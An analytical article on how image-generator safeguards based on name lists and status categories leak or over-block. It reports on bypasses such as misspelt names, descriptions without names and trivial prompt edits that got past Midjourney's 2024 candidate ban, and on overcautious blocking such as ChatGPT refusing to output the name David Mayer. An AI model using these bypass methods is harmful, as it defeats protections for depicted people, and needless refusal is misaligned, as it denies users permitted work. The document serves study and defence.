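# Why safeguards based on lists of names and legal categories leak in generative models

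## How a generator decides whom it may depict

Image and video generators turn a written request into a picture or a short film. Many can also alter a photograph the user supplies. They can depict people who have never existed, and real people well enough that a viewer may mistake the result for a photograph. The companies that run these systems therefore limit whom users may depict and how. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for an image generator inside ChatGPT, describes limits that include protections against sexual deepfakes and a block on photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors.

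To enforce such limits, a company needs *safeguards*, checks that can refuse a request, rewrite it or withhold the finished picture. Many safeguards test something simpler than the picture itself, such as whether a name is on a stored list or whether the person belongs to a legal or social category like minor, deceased person or public figure. But people object to the recognisable picture, and the same picture can come from a misspelt name, a description that names nobody, or a request for a person whose status has changed. A *leak* is a forbidden picture that reaches the user because no check was triggered. *Over-blocking* is the opposite fault, refusing a request that the policy allows.

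### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a photograph of a famous singer on a balcony and gives the singer's name. Before drawing anything, the system runs a *prompt check* on the words of the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check in which a language model compares the request with company policy and refuses it if the two conflict. In the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers did this, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that version. A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as "allowed" and "forbidden", usually after training on labelled examples.

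A language model also rewrites the request. In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation*, a documentation page for developers, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter, although the user's wording left open which animal had it. It also makes both animals cute and friendly, which the user hadn't requested. Such changes matter more when the request includes a person, because the rewriting model can drop a name or replace it with a description before the image model receives any text.

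OpenAI also checks all text and images that enter the image generator. It does this with a monitor, a model it trained to reason about the intent of a prompt and about OpenAI's content policies.

In OpenAI's earlier DALL·E generators, a neural network called a *text encoder* then converts the final prompt into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Inputs with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The image model works from the embedding, so a person's name and a good description of them can produce much the same face, whether or not the name is on a list. The generator in GPT-4o is part of the language model itself, and OpenAI notes that it can use everything that model has learnt.

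In the final step, the *output check*, the monitor examines the finished picture and withholds it if it violates policy. An uploaded photograph needs its own check because it can identify a person even when the prompt contains no name. The monitor assesses the photograph and prompt together, since a harmless photograph and a harmless prompt can combine into a malicious edit.

Other products also check both prompts and outputs. Google's image service reports blocks with numbered codes, and the categories "Child" and "Celebrity" each have one code for a blocked prompt and another for a blocked picture. The error messages OpenAI gives developers can state whether the block arose at the input or the output, according to its longer guide of the same title, *Image generation*. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists checks on prompts, finished video frames and audio transcripts.

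An older test, reported in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), shows how much each stage contributes. OpenAI took 500 prompts from an early trial that were highly likely to produce public figures and ran them through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, including its output check, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

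### From blocklists to rewriting

OpenAI documented its DALL·E filters only in part. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) worked out much of the rest from the outside. They found that DALL·E 2 used a blocklist, a plain list of forbidden words, followed by another filter. They tried 25 blocked words and phrases, including the names of political leaders. Small spelling changes got these past the blocklist, but the later filter rejected every one. They could not establish how that filter worked, but they suspect it compared embeddings, which would mean it checked meaning rather than spelling.

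DALL·E 3 puts a language model in front of the image model. The language model refuses some requests and revises the others. It is instructed not to name public figures, and it also softens harsh language. DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of 42 English prompts that earlier researchers had written to defeat safeguards, and the revisions lowered the prompts' harm scores on OpenAI's own moderation tool by a median of about 84%.

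DALL·E 3 and the older DALL·E 2 differed in which prompts they rejected. Of 84 adversarial prompts in languages with little training text, DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, and accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 rejected. Villa and colleagues then took 100 of the most troubling revised prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and gave them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. These samples are small, and a rejected prompt did not necessarily request a forbidden picture. Some of the 23 may have been harmless requests that the older filter blocked unnecessarily.

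Rewriting also brought a weakness that a simple blocklist does not have. The language model and the text encoder can interpret the same sentence differently, so a name can get through the rewriting step and still affect the picture. Coverage also varied by language, with requests in one language that has little text on the web yielding more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as requests in English.

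### What a rule can test

A *name list* is a list of people whose depiction a company blocks or restricts. The safeguard compares the list with the words of the request. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI added "an extended blocklist for specific public figures" after the early trial. Checking such a list takes little computation and gives an answer before the system starts generating an image. The list is also easy to explain, since a person is either on it or not.

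A *status rule* depends on a person's legal or social category. Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference for developers, includes a setting that allows pictures of adults but not of children. A list of names could not express this rule, because it has to cover children nobody has listed and children who do not exist. But the generator has no birth records to check, so in practice it must infer the category from the wording of the request or the look of the picture.

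An *appearance rule* tests how the picture looks. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it ran every uploaded photograph through a classifier that labeled it as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. Users could not edit photographs of photorealistic children. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child" and warned that it might flag younger-looking adults. The result does not depend on the person's date of birth.

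A policy can thus define whom it protects by status while the filter enforcing it tests something else. OpenAI's policy concerned children, but its classifier judged by appearance. Google's "Celebrity" category is also a status, but a check on the prompt can examine only its words. In a forum thread, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reported that the service had blocked a request for a close-up of a determined man in a sharp suit named John Smith. It returned a code that Google assigns to prompts blocked under "Celebrity". The filter plausibly mistook a very common name for a famous one, though the thread does not establish the cause and a single complaint cannot show how often this happens.

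### Two error rates

Let D mean "the picture recognisably shows a protected person in a forbidden way", and let C mean "a check fires". Two conditional probabilities then describe how a safeguard fails:

- Leak rate = Pr(not C | D), the share of forbidden pictures that no check catches.
- Over-blocking rate = Pr(C | not D), the share of permitted cases that a check stops.

A check's *recall*, Pr(C | D), is the share of forbidden pictures it catches, or one minus the leak rate. For a single check, the over-blocking rate is the *false-positive rate*, the share of permitted pictures or requests it flags.

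Both are hard to measure in practice because a prompt check runs before any picture exists, so the tester has to find out what the system would have drawn. In April 2026, OpenAI dealt with this by generating the pictures first and having an automated grader pick out those that violated policy. It then calculated what share of these each check would have caught on its own. At least one of the two checks would have caught 96.1% in the standard mode. Rewriting adds a further difficulty, because a rewrite that turns a forbidden picture into a harmless one reduces how often D occurs, but the leak rate does not reflect that improvement.

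In an invented example, a generator receives 1,000 requests related to a protected singer, and its only safeguard is a name list. Without any safeguard, 100 of the requests would produce a forbidden picture of her. Of these, 75 use her name and 25 only describe her. The list matches 70 of the 75 names and misses five unusual spellings. Of the 900 permitted requests, 90 contain her name for an innocent reason, such as a namesake or an allowed portrait.

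| | Forbidden picture (D) | Permitted picture (not D) |
|---|---|---|
| Name list fires (C) | 70 | 90 |
| Nothing fires (not C) | 30 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The leak rate is 30/100, or 30%, and recall is 70%. The over-blocking rate is 90/900, or 10%.

The 30 leaks have two causes. Write S for "the request contains her name", the property that the list is supposed to detect. Because the list never fires without the name,

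Pr(not C | D) = Pr(S and not C | D) + Pr(not S | D) = 5% + 25%.

Better spelling correction can shrink the 5%. But even a perfect name list would let through 25% of the forbidden pictures in this example, because the requests for them contain no name.

If a company then adds an output check that catches 24 of the 30 leaks and wrongly flags 9 of the 810 permitted pictures, the leak rate falls to 6% and over-blocking rises to 99/900, or 11%. In general, adding a check without changing the others can never increase leaks or reduce over-blocking.

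The share of blocked requests that were permitted also depends on how common forbidden requests are. Suppose that the name list keeps its 70% recall and 10% false-positive rate, but only 10 requests in 10,000 would produce a forbidden picture. The list then stops 7 forbidden pictures and 999 permitted ones, so nearly everyone it turns away has asked for something the policy allows.

Real systems show the same tension. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on conversations from external *red-teaming*, in which people outside the company deliberately try to make safeguards fail. With only the checks on prompts to the image tool and on finished pictures, the generator scored 0.955 for avoiding forbidden output and 0.941 for not refusing permitted requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, the first score rose to 0.971 and the second fell to 0.856. On prompts that reflected ordinary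 use, the same change raised the first score only from 0.929 to 0.932 and lowered the second only from 0.996 to 0.993.

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar relation across products. They wrote prompts that look harmful but are not, along with harmful counterparts, and tried both on five systems. Systems that were safer on the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean an identical ordering). The harmless prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to everyday use but more useful for comparing systems. For harmless prompts that touched on individual privacy, DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% through its developer interface and 88.0% through ChatGPT. Both used the same generator, so the difference must come largely from the safeguards around it.

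If a company only makes a check stricter or more lenient, it reduces either wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals and increases the other. A check that tests a better property can reduce both, so the correlation across products is not inevitable. The case against lists and categories depends on such a check being possible.

### The argument against substitutes

The case has four steps.

1. The harm lies in who is recognisably depicted.
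2. The rule tests a substitute, a word or a status.
3. Substitute and depiction come apart often enough to matter.
4. A check closer to the depiction would therefore leak less.

Step 1 fits most of the complaints. One exception is a false caption that attaches a real name to a face resembling nobody, where the name causes the harm. In the pictures that concern most people, the harm comes from the *likeness*, the features by which viewers recognise a particular person. Whether step 2 holds depends on the product. It holds by definition for name lists, but less well for current systems that combine several checks, because their output checks already examine the picture.

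Most of the disagreement should be about step 3, which is a question of rates. In the early DALL·E 3 trial, which covered more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures, and OpenAI found that the model occasionally drew such people when no one had asked for them by name. That finding doesn't give a rate, but it means that even a list that matched every name perfectly would have missed some of those pictures. The same gap between prompt and picture occurs with content other than identity. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), which proposes a new safeguard, gives the example of a performer's name that is innocuous as text but tends to produce unsafe pictures because the model associates it with sexual content.

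To train DALL·E 3's output check for sexual content, OpenAI's engineers first labelled pictures by their prompts, counting a picture as unsafe if a text filter had flagged its prompt. Many labels were wrong because flagged prompts could still produce safe pictures. The engineers then corrected the labels with a tool that examined the pictures themselves. On one test set, the false-positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while recall fell only from 87.6% to 87.4%. On pictures from the trial, recall rose from 83.0% to 89.8%. However, this result concerns nudity and sexual content, which a classifier can learn to recognise in general, whereas it cannot learn to recognise a particular person that way.

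That difference is the main difficulty for step 4. A check on the picture removes the leaks that occur because a request contained no name, but it may make more mistakes of its own, and its total leak rate could in principle be higher. The check also needs a record of each protected person's face, so the company still has to decide whose faces to store. Even a perfect portrait doesn't show some of the facts that a policy depends on, such as the sitter's date of birth, whether the sitter is still alive, and whether they consented.

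## Names: misspellings, aliases and people who share a name

A name list works by matching text, but users may misspell a name, leave out its accents or type a nickname. Several people can also share the same name. Whoever runs the list must decide how far a word in a request may differ from a listed name and still count as a match. Allowing more variation catches more altered spellings but also blocks more names of people who aren't on the list.

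### How a filter matches a name

*Exact matching*, the simplest method, blocks a request only if it contains a listed string, character for character. It still needs a rule about where words begin and end. If the list contains the invented name Ann Lee, a filter that ignores capitalization and word boundaries will also block Joann Leeds, because "ann lee" occurs inside that name.

*Text normalisation* converts the request and the list to a standard form before the filter compares them. Typical steps are to change capitals to lower case, strip accents and punctuation, remove extra spaces, and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets with their Latin counterparts. This removes differences that a person would hardly notice. It also merges some distinct names, such as the surnames Peña and Pena.

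*Fuzzy matching* accepts near misses too. The usual measure is the *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A program builds it up from the beginnings of the two strings. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and otherwise

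d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th character of one string equals the j-th character of the other, and 1 if it does not. The three options inside the brackets correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and substituting one (or keeping it, if the two agree). The check fires whenever the distance between the whole strings is at most some threshold t.

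Suppose a list protects an invented singer, Dana Merrow. Users ask for her under six spellings, and ten other people with similar names appear in requests. The filter ignores capitalization.

| Threshold t | Her spellings newly caught | Other people newly blocked | Total caught | Total others blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dana Merrow | Dana Merrow, a dentist | 1 of 6 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 | Dana Merow, Danna Merrow | Dan Merrow, Lana Merrow | 3 of 6 | 3 of 10 |
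| 2 | Dayna Merow, Danah Merroe | Dan Marrow, Diana Morrow, Dana Farrow, Hana Morrow | 5 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | Daina Meroe | Jana Marlow, Diane Morrow, Dana Harlow | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |

The proportions would differ for other names, but raising the threshold can only add matches, both for the singer and for other people. A ten-letter name has roughly 500 strings one edit away from it and more than 100,000 two edits away. Most of those strings aren't anyone's name, but a short, common name is within an edit or two of many real names. A company can reduce false matches by requiring an exact match for short names and allowing more edits for long ones.

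Any threshold will block the dentist, whose name is at distance zero. Fuzzy matching also doesn't help with an *alias*, another name for the same person. If the singer performs as Lark, that string is at least seven edits away from "Dana Merrow" because it is seven characters shorter. A threshold of seven would match many unrelated names. The alias needs its own entry, as do a married name, a nickname and the name written in another script. Each new entry brings its own false matches, and an entry for "Lark" would block pictures of birds.

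### When a misspelling leaks

A misspelling leaks only if two things happen together. The filter must fail to match the altered name, and the generator must still *resolve* it to the person, that is, draw that person's recognisable face. Let M mean "the list matches the altered name" and R mean "the generator draws the listed person". If the list is the only safeguard, then

Pr(leak) = Pr(not M) × Pr(R | not M).

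If 60% of altered spellings got past a filter and 10% of those still produced the right face, 6% of all altered spellings would leak. Counting only the filter's misses would overstate the leak rate tenfold.

M and R can differ because a string matcher compares characters, while a text encoder splits the text into *tokens*, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes an embedding based on its training. A famous surname may be a single token, and changing one letter can break it into several fragments that rarely occurred together in the training text, which changes the embedding a lot. A stage name can share few characters with the legal name but have a similar embedding, because both appeared in captions of the same face. A fuzzy filter can therefore block a misspelling that would have produced a stranger and allow an alias that produces the celebrity.

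Research on text encoders confirms that small changes to text have uneven effects, though most of it concerns scenes and objects. Much of it studies CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, whose text encoder many image generators use. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that changing the case of a query doesn't change its meaning but may change how the model ranks images. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested image generators with altered descriptions and found that on the whole the pictures matched the original text only slightly less well. It also cites earlier work in which changing five characters significantly shifted the content of a picture. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) examines captions in which an attack has altered a few characters, and argues that CLIP needs a more robust text encoder. A typical typing error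 may therefore change a picture much less than a carefully chosen one. When the altered text is a name, a large effect would often help the protected person, because the face would change.

A model can also link a person's face to text other than their name. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes attempts to remove ten celebrities from an image generator by further training. The usual approach targets a keyword, here the celebrity's name, while the alternative used varied prompts for each celebrity, with 20 sets for most of the methods tested. A second AI model scored how closely new pictures resembled the real people. Training on varied prompts erased the likenesses more thoroughly than training on the keyword and did less damage to everything else the generator could draw. If the model had linked each face only to the name, the extra prompts should have made little difference.

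### Do altered names still produce the same face?

The best evidence on R comes from *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), whose main purpose was to determine from pictures alone whether a generator has learned a given person's face. For comparison, the study used names that resemble real ones but belong to nobody famous, so its data also show what happens when a famous name changes slightly.

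The researchers sampled 1,269 public figures from the English Wikipedia, from household names to people few readers look up, spacing them evenly by the logarithm of page views as a measure of fame. They replaced each part of a person's name with a different name from a large pool, choosing the one with the smallest edit distance that began with the same letter. Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster, and Diana Ross became Dyana Rossi. None of the altered names matched any of the roughly 190,000 people in the Wikipedia list used for sampling.

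Four open models each drew four pictures for every name in both sets, using the same neutral prompt. The models were Stable Diffusion XL in its base version (SDXL-Base) and a faster version (SDXL-Turbo), along with Flux1-Dev and the faster Flux1-Schnell. A face-recognition network then turned each face into an embedding, which is similar for two pictures of the same person.

Write e₁, …, e_k for the embeddings of the k pictures of one name (here k = 4), each scaled to length one, and ē for their average. The first measure is *dispersion*, the spread of the faces around that average:

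δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖².

Because every embedding has length one, this equals 1 − ‖ē‖². Four identical faces give 0, and four faces with nothing in common (embeddings at right angles) give 0.75. If a model has learned a person's face, it should draw much the same face each time, so δ should be low.

*Centroid similarity* compares one name with the others. Let ê be the average ē rescaled to length one, and let ê′ range over the rescaled averages for all the other names in the data. Then

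s_cen = max ê · ê′.

A high s_cen means that another name produces nearly the same average face, as expected when the model generates a generic face from hints such as the name's apparent gender or origin. A face the model has learned should be distinctive, so its s_cen should be low.

Neither measure requires a photograph of the real person. To check them, the researchers also computed how closely the pictures for each real name resembled the person's actual photograph, which they call reference similarity:

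s_gt = (1/k) Σ eᵢ · e_gt,

where e_gt is the embedding of that photograph. Together, δ and s_cen explained 58% of the variation in reference similarity for SDXL-Base and between 33% and 44% for the other models. People's own judgements agreed with reference similarity moderately well. In a test with 100 celebrities the correlation was 0.56, but it ranged from 0.36 for Asian faces to 0.74 for white ones, so the measure is less reliable for some groups than for others.

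Alper and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the two scores to tell real names from altered ones. They report its success as an AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen real name higher than a randomly chosen altered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
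| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth of people, the AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The models had mostly not learned these people's faces, so both the real and altered names produced invented faces. Misspelling such a name therefore makes no difference, and blocking the correct spelling prevents few likenesses.

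The famous half of the names matters more for a name list. For SDXL-Base, the classifier sorted about 90% of the names in this half correctly. It would have struggled if altered names had generally produced the celebrity's face, because their pictures would have clustered as tightly as those for the real names. Misspelling is therefore a weaker way around a list than people often assume, at least when it alters every part of the name. A comparison with 100 random names, made by shuffling first names and surnames, supports this. On SDXL-Base, average dispersion was 0.58 for altered names and 0.55 for random names, so faces for the altered names varied slightly more. They should have varied less if many of them had retained a celebrity's face. Centroid similarity differed slightly in the other direction (0.54 against 0.56), but both gaps are small.

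This evidence is indirect, however, because the classifier used only the two scores and never compared the pictures for an altered name with the celebrity's photograph. A few altered names could still have produced a good likeness while barely changing the AUC.

The alterations were also unlike most typing errors. Each replaced every part of the name with another real name, such as "Rossi", which the encoder may associate with other faces. A typing error usually leaves one part of the name unchanged and often produces a string that is nobody's name, such as "Rosss". The generator may match such errors to the right person much more often. *NAMESAKES* does not test them or measure how the chance of a likeness falls as the edit distance grows, which a company would need to know to choose t.

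The results may not carry over to systems that put a language model in front of the generator. Language models are good at recognising misspelt words, and one that corrects the spelling could restore the name before the image model receives it, which would raise R. It could also raise M if the company checks the rewritten prompt against the list as well as the original. Results also varied widely among the four open models. Given the name of the actress Casey Wilson, both versions of SDXL produced a fair likeness (reference similarity above 0.37), while the Flux models drew a generic face (below 0.07). The same list entry may therefore block real likenesses in one product but only generic faces in another.

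### Midjourney's ban on two candidates

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online harm, publicly tested a name list in March 2024, before the US presidential election. For its report *Fake Image Factories*, it tested four image generators with 40 prompts each. Half of the prompts asked for compromising pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The researchers tried each prompt as written and then in edited versions meant to get around the safeguards. They counted a test as a failure if either attempt produced a realistic and misleading picture. Midjourney failed 65% of the tests about the candidates, while ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator failed none.

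Midjourney then banned pictures of Biden and Trump. Its chief executive, David Holz, said he did not want to spend all his time policing political speech, according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) reported that users who asked for pictures of the candidates received a notice that the prompt was banned.

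In June the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the ban. Its report *AI election misinformation* (2024) found that Midjourney still produced misleading pictures in half of the tests on the two candidates, and in 40% of all tests, which also covered several European leaders. ChatGPT failed 3.3% of the time. In some cases the researchers got a picture from Midjourney by making a trivial change to a prompt it had just blocked, and in others they described the politician without using his name. Midjourney did not respond to reporters' requests for comment, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

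The 50% figure combines results for altered text and descriptions, and the organisation's summary does not separate them, so it cannot be used as a leak rate for misspellings. The fall from 65% to 50% can be attributed to the ban only if the prompts in both rounds were comparable. The cases in which a trivial change worked are more informative because they compare the same prompt before and after the change. The filter stopped matching, but the generator still drew the same man. This fits with *NAMESAKES*, since a change that leaves the name fully readable is unlikely to make the encoder produce a different face, whereas replacing every part of the name is likely to. A filter that misses trivial changes is also the easier fault to repair, because ordinary normalisation removes many of these differences and a further check can catch others. Villa and colleagues found that in DALL·E 2, a later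 filter stopped all the small spelling changes that had passed the blocklist.

DIYPhotography's *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president* reported that the ban could also fail when a user gave an office instead of a name. All of these results describe Midjourney in 2024 and are a poor guide to how the current product performs.

### People who share a name

The opposite error became famous at the end of 2024, when ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name David Mayer. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, any prompt that contained the name ended the conversation with an error message, as did roundabout attempts to make the chatbot produce it. Sometimes ChatGPT began an answer and then deleted it partway through. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) inferred a blunt rule that stopped the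 answer if the string appeared. Such a rule applies to the chatbot's own words as well as the user's, which would explain why rephrasing the request did not help.

Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it removed the block on that name within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still caused errors after that.

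OpenAI did not explain the individual cases, but some have a likely cause. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* pointed out that Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT produced false statements about him, and that ChatGPT began to fail on his name about a month later. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. There was no obvious reason for blocking Faber, a television journalist. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, said he had never asked for a block. Turley, also a law professor, had complained publicly about an invented accusation of sexual harassment. He wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that OpenAI had never contacted him and had apparently dealt with the false story by removing him altogether. Even when someone wants protection, a rule that blocks their name blocks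 true statements along with false ones.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, if it was meant to protect any. Many people guessed David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who said he had not requested a block. ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". If the block was meant for him, it would have missed a common form of his name while blocking every other David Mayer.

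David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, died in 2023 at the age of 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) reports that, according to his family, the professor had travel plans thwarted, payments frozen and letters blocked in his last years. OpenAI would not say whether the error that kept ChatGPT from saying the name had any connection with his case. Adding an alias to a watch list can catch more of the right person's activity, but the entry also matches everyone else with that name, though they have done nothing to be on the list.

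Tuning the filter more carefully does not change the error rate for these namesakes. If 95 of every 100 requests that contain a listed name refer to somebody else, an exact match wrongly blocks all 95, and a looser match blocks those and more. The filter can improve only by using more information. Requiring an occupation beside the name is one option, but then requests for the protected person that omit the occupation get through. Entrepreneur reported that after OpenAI removed the block, ChatGPT answered a question about David Mayer by saying that several people have that name and asking which one the user meant. In a text conversation, asking this question resolves most of the difficulty.

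An image generator has a further problem, because the user's answer may not determine whose face appears. If Dana Merrow the dentist asks for a picture of herself by name, a model that has learned only the singer's face under that name may draw the singer. Blocking the request would then prevent a forbidden likeness, even though the request was innocent. If the dentist uploads her own photograph and includes her name in the instructions, the same block is over-blocking. Something similar may have happened to the developer whose request for a man called John Smith came back from Google's service as a celebrity. Alper and colleagues exclude shared names, such as Michael Jordan, which belongs to both a basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher. How often a shared name produces the more famous person's face is therefore unknown, and a company would have to examine the pictures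 to find out.

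## Descriptions: the same person without the name

A user can ask for someone by office, achievement or family relation without typing a name. A name list then has nothing to match, even if it catches every misspelling. Researchers used such descriptions, among other changes, to get past Midjourney's 2024 ban on pictures of Biden and Trump. The safeguard leaks only if the generator links the description to a particular face and no check does.

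### How a description picks out one person

The classic account of such phrases in the philosophy of language comes from Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*. Take the sentence "the author of *Waverley* was a man", about a novel by Walter Scott. Russell read it as a claim that exactly one entity wrote *Waverley* and that this entity was a man. In modern notation, with F(x) for "x wrote *Waverley*" and C(x) for "x was a man", it becomes

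∃x [ F(x) ∧ ∀y (F(y) → y = x) ∧ C(x) ].

The middle part ensures that nobody else fits. "The present King of France" doesn't pick anyone out because nobody fits it, and neither does "a man", because too many people fit. Russell also remarked that infinitely many phrases can denote the same object, so a company that adds a singer's stage name to its list still cannot add every phrase that is true of her alone.

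Two expressions that refer to the same thing are *co-referring*. Usually one can replace the other without making a true sentence false. If Scott was born in Edinburgh, so was the author of *Waverley*. This can fail when a sentence is about what someone knows or believes. In Russell's example, King George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but he surely didn't wish to know whether Scott was Scott. The logician Gottlob Frege raised the same puzzle about "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", which both refer to Venus. His answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* (2008) explains, was that the two expressions share a reference but differ in *sense*, roughly the way each presents the planet. Saul Kripke later argued that a name isn't an abbreviated description, because Aristotle might never have taught Alexander the Great but could not have failed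 to be Aristotle.

Scott wrote *Waverley*, so a policy against depicting him also covers a picture requested as "the author of *Waverley*". A rule that blocks requests containing the word "Scott" would miss that request, because it checks only for the word.

An image generator draws what its training has associated with the words of a description, rather than working out who fits it. If the model never learned to link a phrase to the one person it describes, it may draw a stranger. It may also produce a real person's face from a phrase that fits thousands of people. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3, requests as vague as "a famous pop-star" sometimes produced a real public figure.

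### How often generators recognise a description

According to *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), most models draw Nintendo's Mario when asked for a video-game plumber. Real people are harder to reproduce from a description than fictional characters, because a small change in a face makes it someone else's.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested whether image generators would depict real people from descriptions that didn't name them. GPT-4, a language model, wrote about 300 descriptions of celebrities from ten professions. Six generators drew four pictures for each description, and a face-recognition model compared the results with five genuine photographs of the person. Most generators did better with politicians, actors and athletes than with artists and poets. The generators also succeeded more often with more famous celebrities, whom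 the researchers sorted into three levels of fame by number of search results.

A description can produce a likeness only if the model has learned the person's face and links the description to it. Low success with poets could come from a failure of either condition. The earlier finding that models have mostly not learned the faces of obscure people suggests that unlearned faces explain much of it. The test also defines "description" loosely, since the text for Michael Jackson included his nickname, which a company could put on a name list as an alias.

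Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion produced the described celebrities more often than DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which tended to draw invented people who matched parts of the description. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, since DALL·E 3 had the highest overall success rate of the six models on descriptions of landmarks, foods, logos and other well-known things, at 89%, against 82% for the weakest. Yang and colleagues attribute that result to DALL·E 3's link to GPT-4, and the lower rate on celebrities to OpenAI's privacy rules. If they are right, the world knowledge that helps a generator interpret a description can also help a safeguard interpret it.

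### The Princeton audit

The most systematic study of how safeguards respond to changes in wording is *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025), an audit by researchers at Princeton University. It tested requests that keep the name and change the words around it, so it provides little direct evidence about descriptions. But it shows how consistent the checks are before anyone tries to get around them.

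The researchers wanted prompts that resembled what people might request during a campaign. From May to July 2024 they collected headlines from 31 news sites, some of high journalistic quality and some of low. They chose 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear. For politicians with too few headlines, they took headlines about the party's presidential candidate and changed the name. They made all 25 of Walz's headlines this way. GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph and wrote a paraphrase of it, for a total of 400 prompts.

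Every week for 18 weeks, from 4 August to 30 November, the researchers sent all 400 prompts to three platforms: OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core, and StarryAI, a smaller art-oriented service that ran a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each platform received 7,200 requests. OpenAI blocked 1,227 (17.0%), Stability AI blocked 1,063 (14.8%) and StarryAI blocked none.

The two companies had similar totals but behaved very differently over time. OpenAI's weekly rate generally stayed between 15% and 20%. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until the end of October, two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64%, 85 times that of the week before. It stayed high until two weeks after the election. Four weeks at 64% come to about 1,020 blocked requests, nearly all of Stability AI's total, so its average of 14.8% is not close to its rate in any week. The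 company never announced the change, according to *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. An audit in mid-October would have found hardly any limits on pictures of politicians, even though the platform became one of the strictest a couple of weeks later.

During the strict period, Stability AI blocked 96% of the prompts about the four candidates on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other four politicians. Some prompts about the other politicians also named a candidate. In one example from Greene and colleagues, Mark Kelly gives a speech against Donald Trump. A list of only the candidates' names would therefore have blocked some prompts about other people. OpenAI blocked the two groups of prompts at almost the same rate (14.5% and 14%).

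The audit also compared decisions about a prompt with decisions about its paraphrase, and decisions about the same prompt on different platforms.

| Comparison | Both blocked, among cases with at least one block | Same decision, among all cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: prompt and paraphrase | 25% | 80% |
| Stability AI: prompt and paraphrase | 96% | 99% |
| OpenAI and Stability AI: same prompt | 10% | 74% |
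| OpenAI and StarryAI: same prompt | 0% | 83% |
| Stability AI and StarryAI: same prompt | 0% | 85% |

Greene and colleagues describe the 25% as the probability that OpenAI blocked one version given that it blocked the other. Their other figures fit the definition in the table better. Let p be the share of prompts that OpenAI blocked and b the share of pairs in which it blocked both versions. OpenAI blocked at least one version in a share 2p − b of the pairs, so

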